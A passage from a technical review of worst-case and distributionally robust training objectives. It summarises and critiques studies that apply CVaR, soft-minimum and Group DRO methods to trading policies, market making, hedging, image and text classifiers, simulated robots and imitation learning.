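year's score = 100 × Rᵃ × D¹⁻ᵃ × activity penalty

The constant a sets the balance between return and drawdown. The activity penalty is 1 if the program trades often enough and lower if it doesn't. The objective is the mean score in the worst 30% of years, with the number of years rounded up. The search uses three quarters of the data from 2018 to 2025, or about six years, so the objective is the mean of the worst two. This is CVaR with α = 2/3 rather than a soft-minimum, because those two years get equal weight and the other four get none.

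Yang and colleagues compared four objectives for programs that pick Chinese shares from the CSI 300 index. The table shows average results from three searches, tested on about two years of later data.

| Objective | Sharpe ratio | Annual return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 30% of years | 1.63 | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Worst 30% of years, without the activity penalty | 0.73 | 10.4% | 12.7% |
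| Average year | 0.44 | 6.1% | 18.7% |
| Whole period scored at once | 0.77 | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| Holding the index | 0.97 | 17.7% | 15.7% |

In this experiment, scoring each year separately and averaging the scores did worse than scoring the whole period at once. Concentrating on the worst years did better than scoring the whole period, but only when combined with the activity penalty.

The need for an activity penalty contrasts with Wood and colleagues' claim that worst-case training makes a policy more active. Scoring by return and drawdown creates different incentives from scoring by Sharpe ratio. A policy that hardly ever trades has a return and a drawdown near zero in every year, which is a decent result for a bad year. Shrinking every position brings no such benefit under a Sharpe ratio. Worst-case training is therefore likely to favour inactivity when windows are scored by return and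 drawdown.

The test period is only two years, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.7. The lead of 1.19 over the average-year objective would be significant at the 5% level if the two programs' returns had a correlation above about 0.63, which is plausible for programs that can only buy shares from the same index. The lead of 0.86 over the whole-period objective would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.81. Yang and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.17 for these Sharpe ratios, but those measure how much the three searches differed, not the luck of the two test years, which all the searches shared.

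As with DeePM, every change to the full method made it much worse. Removing the memory of earlier attempts reduced the Sharpe ratio to 0.80, and three other changes to the search gave between 0.94 and 0.98. The full method may therefore owe some of its lead to having been developed for this setting, which is also the most favourable of the four in the study. TradeGrad had a higher Sharpe ratio than the other automated methods in all four settings, but it beat holding the index in only two. When it picked US shares, its Sharpe ratio was 1.07 and the index's was 1.26, although its largest drawdown was 3.9% compared with the index's 18.9%.

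### Robust market making

A market maker continuously offers to buy an asset slightly below the current price and sell it slightly above. It earns the difference when both orders trade, but a run of trades in one direction leaves it with a large position that can lose value. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied when a worst-case objective helps with this problem.

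Their adversary changes a model's predictions rather than reweighting windows. The model predicts how prices, orders and liquidity will change at the next step, and the adversary can replace that prediction with any nearby one. Optimal transport defines "nearby" by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one prediction into another. The adversary can therefore produce conditions that never occurred in the data. The policy maximises its expected reward against the worst allowed prediction at every step. The reward is the earnings from trades minus trading costs and a penalty for holding a large position.

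The soft-minimum reappears when Chen and colleagues rewrite this problem in its dual form. For each outcome that the model predicts, the program samples perturbed versions z and calculates g(z), the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows. It then takes

−λδ ln(average of exp(−g(z)/(λδ)))

which is a soft-minimum with temperature λδ. The program learns λ, much as it would learn the temperature for entropic value-at-risk, while the trainer chooses δ and the size of the region of allowed predictions.

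They trained the policies in a simulated stable market calibrated to real trading data, and tested them there and in five disturbed markets. The next table compares the robust policy that had the best validation Sharpe ratio with an ordinary policy. The Sharpe ratios in the table are the mean profit of a simulated run divided by its standard deviation. They are not annualised, so they are much larger than the others in this section.

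| Test market | Change in mean profit | Change in standard deviation | Ratio, ordinary policy | Ratio, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | −2.1% | −20.5% | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| Volatile prices | −2.7% | −20.1% | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| Low liquidity | −0.6% | −24.8% | 31.5 | 41.6 |
| Excess buyers | +0.2% | −40.2% | 16.9 | 28.4 |
| Excess sellers | −0.5% | −45.3% | 12.9 | 23.4 |
| Orders hard to fill | −10.4% | −29.2% | 27.4 | 34.7 |

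Unlike the DeePM results, these show the expected trade-off of slightly lower profits in most markets for much steadier ones. The robust policy helped most when orders came mainly from one side. With excess sellers, its average final position was 53 units, compared with 125 for the ordinary policy. It gave up the most profit when orders were hard to fill. In those markets it quoted prices about 10% further from the market price, which made its orders even less likely to trade.

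Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness becomes more valuable as the market moves away from the one used for training. That holds for one-sided order flow, where the ratio rose by 68% and 82%. But with volatile prices it rose by 22%, about the same as the 23% in the stable market.

Selecting a policy by average profit removed most of the protection. In all six markets, the mildest robust settings compared had the highest validation profit, and the selected policy behaved much like the ordinary one. This is the problem with average validation scores described in the discussion of temperature.

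Chen and colleagues also report that δ affects the policy's quotes far more than the size of the allowed region does. They take this to mean that how cautiously a policy responds to uncertainty matters more than how much uncertainty it admits. The comparison depends on the values they chose, which were 0.1 and 1 for δ and 0.0001 and 4 for the region. δ and the region's size have different units, so the sizes of the two changes can't be compared directly. Raising δ also changes more than the soft-minimum's temperature, because it makes the program scatter the perturbed outcomes more widely and so exposes the policy to more extreme conditions.

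They then tested the approach on two liquid shares, Apple and Tesla, and two less liquid ones, McCormick and Twilio, in 2019 and 2020. Robustness improved performance in the liquid shares, but too much of it could reduce profits in the less liquid ones by limiting trades. This matches the result from the simulated market in which orders were hard to fill.

### Hedging when the regime changes

Training a policy against bad outcomes protects it only if those outcomes resemble the ones it will meet. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* by training hedging policies on the same risk measure but in different simulators. A bank that has sold an option hedges by trading the underlying share, so that gains on the share offset what it may have to pay. The right trades depend on the share's volatility, which the bank has to estimate.

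The risk measure was spectral, meaning it sorts the simulated losses and gives more weight to the larger ones. The weight is proportional to exp(4p), where p is a loss's position in the ranking, from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The worst outcome counts 55 times as much as the best, however far apart they are, whereas a soft-minimum's weights depend on the gaps between scores. The spectral weights always have a KL divergence of 0.48 nats from equal weights, so this measure behaves more like entropic value-at-risk with a fixed budget than like entropic risk at a fixed temperature.

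Both simulators used the same possible volatilities. One drew a volatility at the start of each path and kept it fixed, while the other redrew it with 1% probability each day. The policies observed the share for 64 days and then hedged for another 64. The table gives their risk scores multiplied by 100, where lower is better. The last two rows show the cases with the largest differences in each direction.

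| Test | Trained with fixed volatility | Trained with changing volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with fixed volatility | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Paths with occasional changes | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Case most favourable to training with changes | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Case most favourable to fixed volatility | 5.42 | 5.93 |

Training with changes reduced the risk by up to 9%. The reduction was largest when volatility was low while the policies observed the market and then jumped before they started hedging. The averages in the first two rows are almost identical for the policies because about half of the 64-day hedging periods contained no redraw, and many redraws produced a similar volatility. The policy trained with changes did worse mainly when volatility stayed low throughout.

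Both policies were trained on a risk measure that emphasised large losses, and both encountered high volatility during training. But volatility never changed partway through any of the fixed-volatility policy's training paths, so reweighting them could not have prepared it for such a change. The same limit applies to windows of market history. If every training window contains a single regime, the adversary can emphasise the bad regimes but not the transitions between them.

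Mueller and colleagues found similar results when the uncertain quantity was the correlation between a share's price and its volatility, or the volatilities of two shares and the correlation between them. They also report that policies trained with changing conditions did better on real market data.

### Recognising the regime instead

A policy that can recognise the current regime may not need to compromise between regimes. If a trader could identify each window's conditions at the start, they would do best to use policy A in windows 1 to 3 and policy B in window 4. The scores would be 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Their mean of 1.25 is higher than A's 1.0 and B's 0.8, and their minimum is the same as B's.

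The trader can beat A's mean score without recognizing every window correctly. If the trader picks the right policy in each window with probability r, the expected mean score is 0.55 + 0.70r, which is higher than A's when r is above about 0.64. At r = 0.9, the expected mean is 1.18 and the expected score in window 4 is 0.4. But one time in ten the trader would use A in window 4 and score −0.5, which may be unacceptable to a fund that cannot survive a bad quarter.

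Daniel and Moskowitz's version of momentum trading, which adjusts its bets to forecast conditions, is a real example of the benefit.

The hedging experiment shows how a policy can fail to recognize a change in volatility. Mueller and colleagues trained small networks to read the volatility from each policy's internal memory, and found that both policies had learned to estimate it without regime labels. When they raised the volatility from 10% to 30%, the estimate in the policy trained with changes moved quickly and became less certain. The other policy's estimate moved slowly, and the small network's uncertainty band around it stayed narrow.

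The slow response was reasonable given the training data. If volatility never changes within a path, old observations are as informative as new ones, and a policy's uncertainty about volatility should steadily shrink. Mueller and colleagues showed how relying on old observations can hurt performance in a simpler investment problem. A policy designed for a fixed average return made larger bets and did better at first, but when the average return turned negative, it kept relying on old data and finished behind.

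A policy can combine regime recognition with worst-case training. The hedging policies used an estimate of volatility to choose their trades, and the risk measure determined how cautious they were about the remaining losses. DeePM can also adapt its positions to recent prices, but Wood and colleagues give it no regime labels and rely on the soft-minimum to handle variation between regimes. Recognition is most useful when regimes last long enough to identify and the historical data contain several changes between them. When a regime can cause most of its losses before anyone recognises it, as in a two-week crash, the policy needs to be cautious beforehand.

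## Evidence from classifiers with known groups

A trading policy has only one test history, so every comparison between objectives is noisy. Image and text classifiers give clearer results because many datasets label each example's group, and researchers can measure accuracy on hundreds or thousands of new examples from the worst group. These groups correspond to windows in the trading problem.

### Group DRO with standard and strong regularisation

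Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, ran the founding experiment with Group DRO. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which means training for the worst case over a set of data distributions near the observed one. They used three datasets, each with a shortcut that works for most examples and fails for a small group:

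- Waterbirds has photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA has celebrity faces, which the classifier sorts into blond and dark-haired. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs they appear in a sentence that the first one implies.

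The team compared Group DRO with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. They also varied the regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. The table gives the accuracy (%) on the worst group.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Ordinary, training data | Ordinary, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
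|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
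| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both ordinary training and Group DRO fitted nearly every training example in every group. In this setting Group DRO gained nothing over ordinary training on CelebA, 0.7 points on MultiNLI and 17 points on Waterbirds, although the paper's text reports no improvement on Waterbirds. With strong regularisation the networks could no longer fit every example, so the objective determined which ones they got wrong. Group DRO avoided the loss of accuracy on small groups that occurred with ordinary training.

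Strong regularisation made ordinary training worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. Tuning regularisation for an average objective may therefore select a setting at which switching to a worst-case objective makes little difference.

When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. The gains were five to thirteen standard errors. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. A worst-case objective should produce this trade-off, but DeePM's results did not show it.

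Small groups remained easier to overfit even with a strong penalty. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. To compensate, the team added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the trainer chooses. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. With trading windows of equal length, the correction would add the same amount to every loss and leave the adversarial weights unchanged. It could help when the windows are regimes of different lengths.

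### Why the weights can stop mattering

Suppose a network is large enough to bring every group's training loss to zero. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, so the same network is optimal for the average, the worst group and every objective in between. Many networks may fit the training data perfectly, though, and some will do better than others on new data. The weights could still help by steering training towards a better one, but in simple cases they don't.

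For example, a linear model might have three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. One example has inputs (1, 0, 1) and a target of 1, and the other has inputs (0, 1, 1) and a target of −1. Every training step adds some multiple of each example's inputs to the parameters, so they always have the form (a, b, a + b). The only parameters of that form that fit both examples are (1, −1, 0). Giving one example ten times the weight makes the model fit it sooner, but training still ends at (1, −1, 0). Training can't reach (0, −2, 1), which also fits both examples perfectly, however the examples are weighted.

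*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved this for linear models with more parameters than examples, and an approximate version for very wide neural networks. The result holds even if the weights change during training, as Group DRO's do, provided they settle at positive values. In a small experiment with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed balancing weights and Group DRO all reached the same parameters. A penalty on large parameters makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with the CelebA results.

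The weights of a soft-minimum at a fixed temperature also even out as the losses approach zero. A fixed KL budget would keep them uneven, but training would still reach the same endpoint as with equal weights.

The usual loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero, and for an example classified correctly by a wide margin m, it is about exp(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives exp(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 10 has the same effect as cutting the margin by 2.3, which matters much less at a margin of 100 than at a margin of 3. If training continues after the network has classified every example correctly, the margins keep growing and the weights gradually stop affecting the boundary between the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes this effect formally.

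Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already observed this in practice in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, where they trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights mattered early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data most of them had no visible effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is for majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout did not, probably because it doesn't stop the parameters, and therefore the margins, from growing.

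The theory describes very wide networks that train indefinitely. In practice, training stops sooner, and Group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds, with perfect training accuracy, suggests that the group weights can affect what a network learns even when it fits all the training data.

### Reweighting examples instead of groups

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that worst-case training also returns the ordinary classifier when the adversary can reweight every example separately.

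If the score counts mistakes, each example's loss is 0 or 1. An adversary that reweights individual examples does the most harm by shifting weight from all the correct examples to all the wrong ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the overall error rate. Suppose there are ten equal groups. One classifier gets every example in one group wrong and makes no other mistakes, for an overall error rate of 10%, and another gets 12% wrong in every group. The first classifier then has the lower worst-case error. But an adversary that must give the same weight to every example in a group can push the first classifier's error to 100%, while the second's stays at 12%.

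Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for the smoother losses used to train classifiers. With these losses, reweighting examples is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

They solve this by fixing the groups in advance and suggest, among other options, grouping examples by when and where they were collected, much as trading windows do. With KL divergence, their objective is entropic value-at-risk over groups. They set the budget to 0.5 nats, which corresponds to a confidence level of 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. They trained linear classifiers in twelve comparisons and scored each classifier by its highest error under any reweighting of the groups within the budget. The group version had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in eleven of the twelve comparisons, while the version that reweighted examples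 did so in only two. On a letter-recognition dataset, the group version cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the average error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

Linear classifiers usually cannot fit all their training data, so these experiments avoid vanishing losses. The experiments show that reweighting groups works when there is a trade-off between them.

### Can a trading policy memorise its windows?

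These experiments all used predictors with known targets, so we can only infer whether the results carry over to trading policies. A Sharpe ratio has no equivalent of zero loss. Returns are so noisy that window scores normally stay far apart throughout training, and the adversarial weights keep influencing what the policy learns. In DeePM, for example, removing the soft-minimum lengthened the average holding period from 7 to 18 days, so the weights clearly affected the policy that training produced.

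A large network could still memorise the windows. Suppose daily returns are normally distributed and a policy has memorised the direction of every day in its training history. If it always takes positions of the same size, its Sharpe ratio will be about 21 in every window, calm or turbulent. The adversary will still favour some windows because the scores will differ a little, but a low score will no longer indicate conditions that the policy handles badly. Concentrating on a few windows makes memorisation easier. A 63-day window has about as many days as Waterbirds has training images of waterbirds on land, although a policy that trades 50 contracts makes many decisions each day.

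Early stopping and penalties on large parameters are therefore at least as important for soft-minimum training as for pooled training. The trainer should tune them while using the soft-minimum, because the settings that work best for a pooled score may allow too much memorisation.

### Wrong labels and DORO

An adversary that gives more weight to examples with high losses will also give more weight to mislabeled ones, because a good classifier has a high loss on them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *DORO* with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They trained without group labels, using either CVaR or a similar objective that limits the chi-squared divergence. Both methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between passes through the data.

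The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. Both robust methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them inaccurate and unstable again, while ordinary training got only slightly worse. The label-flipping test is more convincing, because removing high-loss examples also removed some that were merely difficult.

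DORO ignores the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy (%) on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments.

| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
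| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO helped in all six comparisons, though the gain of 0.6 points for chi-squared on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. With CVaR on CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes from 11.5 to 4.0 points. But robust training without group labels lowered average accuracy on that dataset, from 95.0% with ordinary training to 82.8% with CVaR, and DORO did not remove the gap.

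DORO cannot distinguish wrong labels from rare but valid examples. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data, so ignoring the hardest 1% could remove all of it. Performance was best at ε = 0.5% and fell when ε was too large. Zhai and colleagues chose such settings using validation data with group labels, which people who need a method for unlabelled groups may not have. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even to estimate an average from contaminated data.

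Wrong labels seemed less harmful in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which trained sets of image classifiers that gave extra weight to high-loss examples. With 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, these classifiers still outperformed ones that gave extra weight to random examples. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels produce erratic losses, while examples from neglected groups have high losses throughout training. That may not hold once a network starts to memorise its training data.

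Averaging over known groups offers some protection, since a few wrong labels have little effect on a large group's loss. Theory is starting to cover this case. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for training a single artificial neuron with arbitrarily corrupted labels, and proves that the algorithm's result is within a constant factor of the best possible. The objective can penalize uneven group weights, and using KL divergence as the penalty would make it a soft-minimum over groups.

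Ignoring the highest losses is riskier with trading windows, because dropping the worst of 20 quarters removes 5% of the history and possibly its only crisis. Because there are so few windows, a trader can instead inspect the prices in the most heavily weighted ones and correct any errors.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Much of Group DRO's advantage over ordinary training comes from giving small groups more weight. Balanced sampling does this without an adversary by drawing from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues included it in their tuned comparison, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar comparison with group reweighting as the simple method. The figures are worst-group test accuracy (%).

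| Comparison | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ordinary | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 | – |
| 2019 | Balanced sampling | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 | – |
| 2019 | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | – |
| 2025 | Ordinary | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| 2025 | Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| 2025 | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |

In the 2019 comparison, balanced sampling achieved almost 90% of Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds and CelebA. It failed on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues suggest it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO adjusts to each group's difficulty as well as its rarity. Three of the Group DRO figures in the 2025 table match the 2019 ones exactly and are probably not new runs, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks. On CivilComments, the simple method was slightly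 ahead.

A trader with regime labels can do the equivalent of balanced sampling by training on the unweighted average of the regimes' scores, which is worth trying before a soft-minimum. Without labels, weighting equal-length windows equally doesn't balance the regimes, because a rare regime fills few windows. The soft-minimum can give those windows more weight, but only if the policy scores badly in them.

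A second simple method is deep feature reweighting, which trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The rationale is that the network has already learned to detect both the bird and the background but relies too much on the background. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the group balance of both the training and retraining sets. They found that retraining helped mainly when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set, so the benefit comes from the balance rather than from training in two stages.

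They reach the same conclusion about automatic feature reweighting, a variant that needs no group labels for training. It weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), with a correction for class size, where p is the probability the first network assigned to the right answer. These are a soft-minimum's adversarial weights at a temperature of 1/γ, calculated once and then held constant. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to the extra weight it gives small groups.

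*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared Group DRO with last-layer retraining when data are scarce. Eight of the nine cases had only 1,000 images for training and validation, with eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. Averaged over the nine cases, worst-group accuracy was 22% for the original networks, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after Group DRO. Group DRO did better than last-layer retraining in seven cases.

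The comparison was not ideal for either method. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, and they reused training images for the last layer, which usually works less well than using new ones. They also had very little data for deciding when to stop. A group with two validation images can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. In one case Group DRO ended with a worst-group accuracy of 4.8%, below the original network's 7.3%. A trader with eight validation quarters would also have little data for deciding when to stop training.

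The best method on average, at 63%, added new examples instead of reweighting old ones. It altered images until the network's prediction changed, then kept those whose correct label had stayed the same. Many of these images belonged to the rare groups. The method had extra help from a second network, trained on balanced data, which judged the labels in place of a human expert. Still, reweighting cannot add variety to a group with only eight examples.

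## Evidence from control and language-model training

In control and language-model training, the windows are simulated environments, tasks, or the criteria used to score an answer. The trainer can usually collect more data for each. Most of the robot studies use CVaR rather than a soft-minimum.

### Training on the worst simulations

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot because the simulator's physics is slightly wrong. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward while its mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied. At each training step, they drew 240 versions of the robot, ran one episode on each and updated the policy using only the worst fraction ε of the episodes. They set ε to 1 for the first half of training, so those updates used every episode. After training, they tested each policy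 on a grid of physical settings.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average properties | 1,710 | 414 | 646 |
| Varied robots, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

Training on varied robots nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst tenth of episodes then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. The mean may drop more on the mix of robots used in training, because a grid tends to include more extreme settings than that mix did. At ε = 0.5 the 10th percentile was slightly worse than when training on all the episodes. This may be luck, since the table shows variation between test robots but not between repeated training runs.

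The policy also worked in some conditions that were absent from its training. When the training robots all had the same mass but varied in other properties, the policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied too. For a robot far outside the training range, Rajeswaran and colleagues used data from it to correct the simulator's settings. Five episodes were enough to find a policy that could roughly keep hopping without falling.

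### How training on failures hides the successes

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained on all the episodes at first, because training on only a small fraction ε of the worst ones made early learning unstable. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the underlying problem "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. This path has the highest average score, while a longer path avoids the zone.

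An untrained agent wanders and rarely reaches the target. The worst 5% of its episodes contain only wandering and fees, so a policy trained on them never learns from an episode in which the agent reached the target by the long path.

Learning can even stop completely. The CVaR gradient multiplies each selected episode's contribution by the difference between its return and the cut-off for the worst 5%. If all the selected episodes have the same low return, every difference is zero. In the maze, as many as 90% of episodes under standard CVaR training reached neither the target nor the guard and had identical returns. Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a policy is very unlikely to recover. If the lowest 25% of its returns are identical and each batch has 400 episodes, its chance of recovering within a million steps is below one in ten million.

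A soft-minimum over episodes uses every episode, but at low temperatures it can have a similar problem. Suppose that 89% of episodes fail with a return of −32, 10% succeed with −4, and 1% meet a guard and end at −60. The policy gradient multiplies each episode's contribution by the following amounts:

| Objective | Failure | Success | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −2.5 | +25.5 | −30.5 |
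| Soft-minimum, τ = 10 | +0.6 | +9.4 | −145 |
| Soft-minimum, τ = 2 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −198 |

At τ = 2, training encourages failures and successes equally. The policy learns to avoid the guard but gets almost no information about how to reach the target.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts by training on all the episodes and gradually narrows to the share with the lowest returns. It also learns which conditions produce low returns, such as a guard on duty, and simulates them more often. The agent practises in hard conditions while still learning from the attempts that go well. In the maze, the agent trained with CeSoR found the long path, which the agent given standard CVaR training failed to find. In a driving test, ordinary training led to an accident and standard CVaR training produced an agent that stayed too far behind the car in front, while the agent trained with CeSoR kept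 a safe distance. CeSoR had higher average and worst-case returns than standard CVaR training in all three of the study's benchmarks. The method works only where the trainer can control the conditions.

### Selecting tasks instead of episodes

Another way to keep the successes is to select hard tasks rather than bad episodes. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) does this in meta-reinforcement learning, where a policy must use experience to adapt to each new task, such as controlling a robot with an unfamiliar mass. The method averages the returns within each task, picks the tasks with the lowest averages and trains the policy on all their episodes, including the good ones.

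Selecting tasks also removes a bias in the gradient. When the policy changes, the probability of each episode changes too, and episodes move in and out of the worst share. The CVaR gradient is then correct only if the program subtracts exactly the cut-off return. Subtracting a critic's predictions instead, as most modern algorithms do, can make the gradient point the wrong way. But a policy cannot change how often each task occurs, so Greenberg and colleagues proved that subtracting a critic's predictions leaves the task gradient unbiased. The same reasoning applies to market windows, whose frequency in the history is fixed.

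Greenberg and colleagues' simplest method, CVaR-ML, had an unbiased gradient but failed to learn in every experiment with a simulated cheetah. It discarded all but the worst 5% of tasks in each batch, which they suggest left too little data to learn from. When the cheetah's mass varied, the method's average return on the worst 5% of test tasks was 38, compared with 1,072 for ordinary training with the VariBAD algorithm. They also ran each task only once per update, so the selection of the worst tasks depended partly on luck.

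The better method, RoML, draws hard tasks more often and learns from every task it draws. It improved the worst-5% return in all 18 comparisons with ordinary training, each repeated 30 times. The gain varied widely. On the cheetah with varying mass, the return rose by 17%, to 1,259, but on a four-legged robot with varying body properties it rose only from 1,365 to 1,368. The average return over all tasks improved slightly in five of the 18 comparisons.

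*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) trains policies to maximise average return while requiring the worst 10% of episodes to stay above a minimum. The policies switch between reusable skills, called "options", such as walking on slippery ground or jumping onto a box. On three simulated robots, the method had better worst-case results than training for average return, and better average results than two forms of worst-case training.

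They set the minimum at the best worst-case result the other methods had achieved. Someone starting a new project would have to train those methods first or guess what is possible. If the guess is too high, the penalty for missing it keeps growing and the average has less and less influence on training.

### When the reward is uncertain

A robot that learns from human demonstrations may be unable to tell which of several goals the person had in mind. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, treat each plausible reward function as a window. Their method, PG-BROIL, maximises

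λ × average return + (1 − λ) × worst-case measure

The main experiments use CVaR as the worst-case measure, and an appendix uses entropic risk. The entropic version uses the soft-minimum's adversarial weights, adjusted for the probability of each reward function. The program can score every episode under every reward function without running the robot again, so every window has enough data.

In one test, a robot could take a short cut across uncertain ground. Crossing it had a 70% chance of earning 40 or 50 points, a 5% chance of losing 40 and a 5% chance of losing 500, for an average gain of 5. With a high λ the robot went straight across, and with a low λ it took a longer route with a lower expected return. Entropic risk gave similar results, except that at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 the robot still crossed the edge of the area, which the CVaR policies avoided entirely.

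In another test, hedging improved performance without a trade-off. A robot had to infer from three comparisons between demonstrations that it should collect rubbish and stay out of a border area. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for a policy trained on the average of the plausible reward functions and 3.4 for the best of the other methods. It also spent the least time in the border area.

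The average reward function gave about as much credit for staying in the central area as for collecting rubbish, so a policy could score well without collecting rubbish. Many of the plausible reward functions penalised time in the central area, so a policy that had to satisfy all the plausible functions collected rubbish instead. Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ they tried, which favours their method, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Entropic risk again gave similar results.

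### Entropic risk as protection against changed dynamics

Entropic risk over whole episodes also protects against errors in a simulator's physics. In 2012 Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved an exact equivalence. With costs as negative rewards,

entropic risk of total cost = maximum over changed dynamics of [expected total cost − τ × expected sum of KL divergences]

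As in the game version of Howard and Matheson's problem, the adversary changes the next state's probabilities at every step, and the sum adds up the KL divergences of those changes. A policy that minimises entropic risk under the original dynamics is therefore also the best policy against this adversary. The theorem has several conditions:

- The episode has a fixed, finite number of steps, and the total cost is not discounted.
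- The state and action determine the immediate cost exactly. An extension in the same paper covers random costs.
- The adversary cannot make an impossible transition possible.

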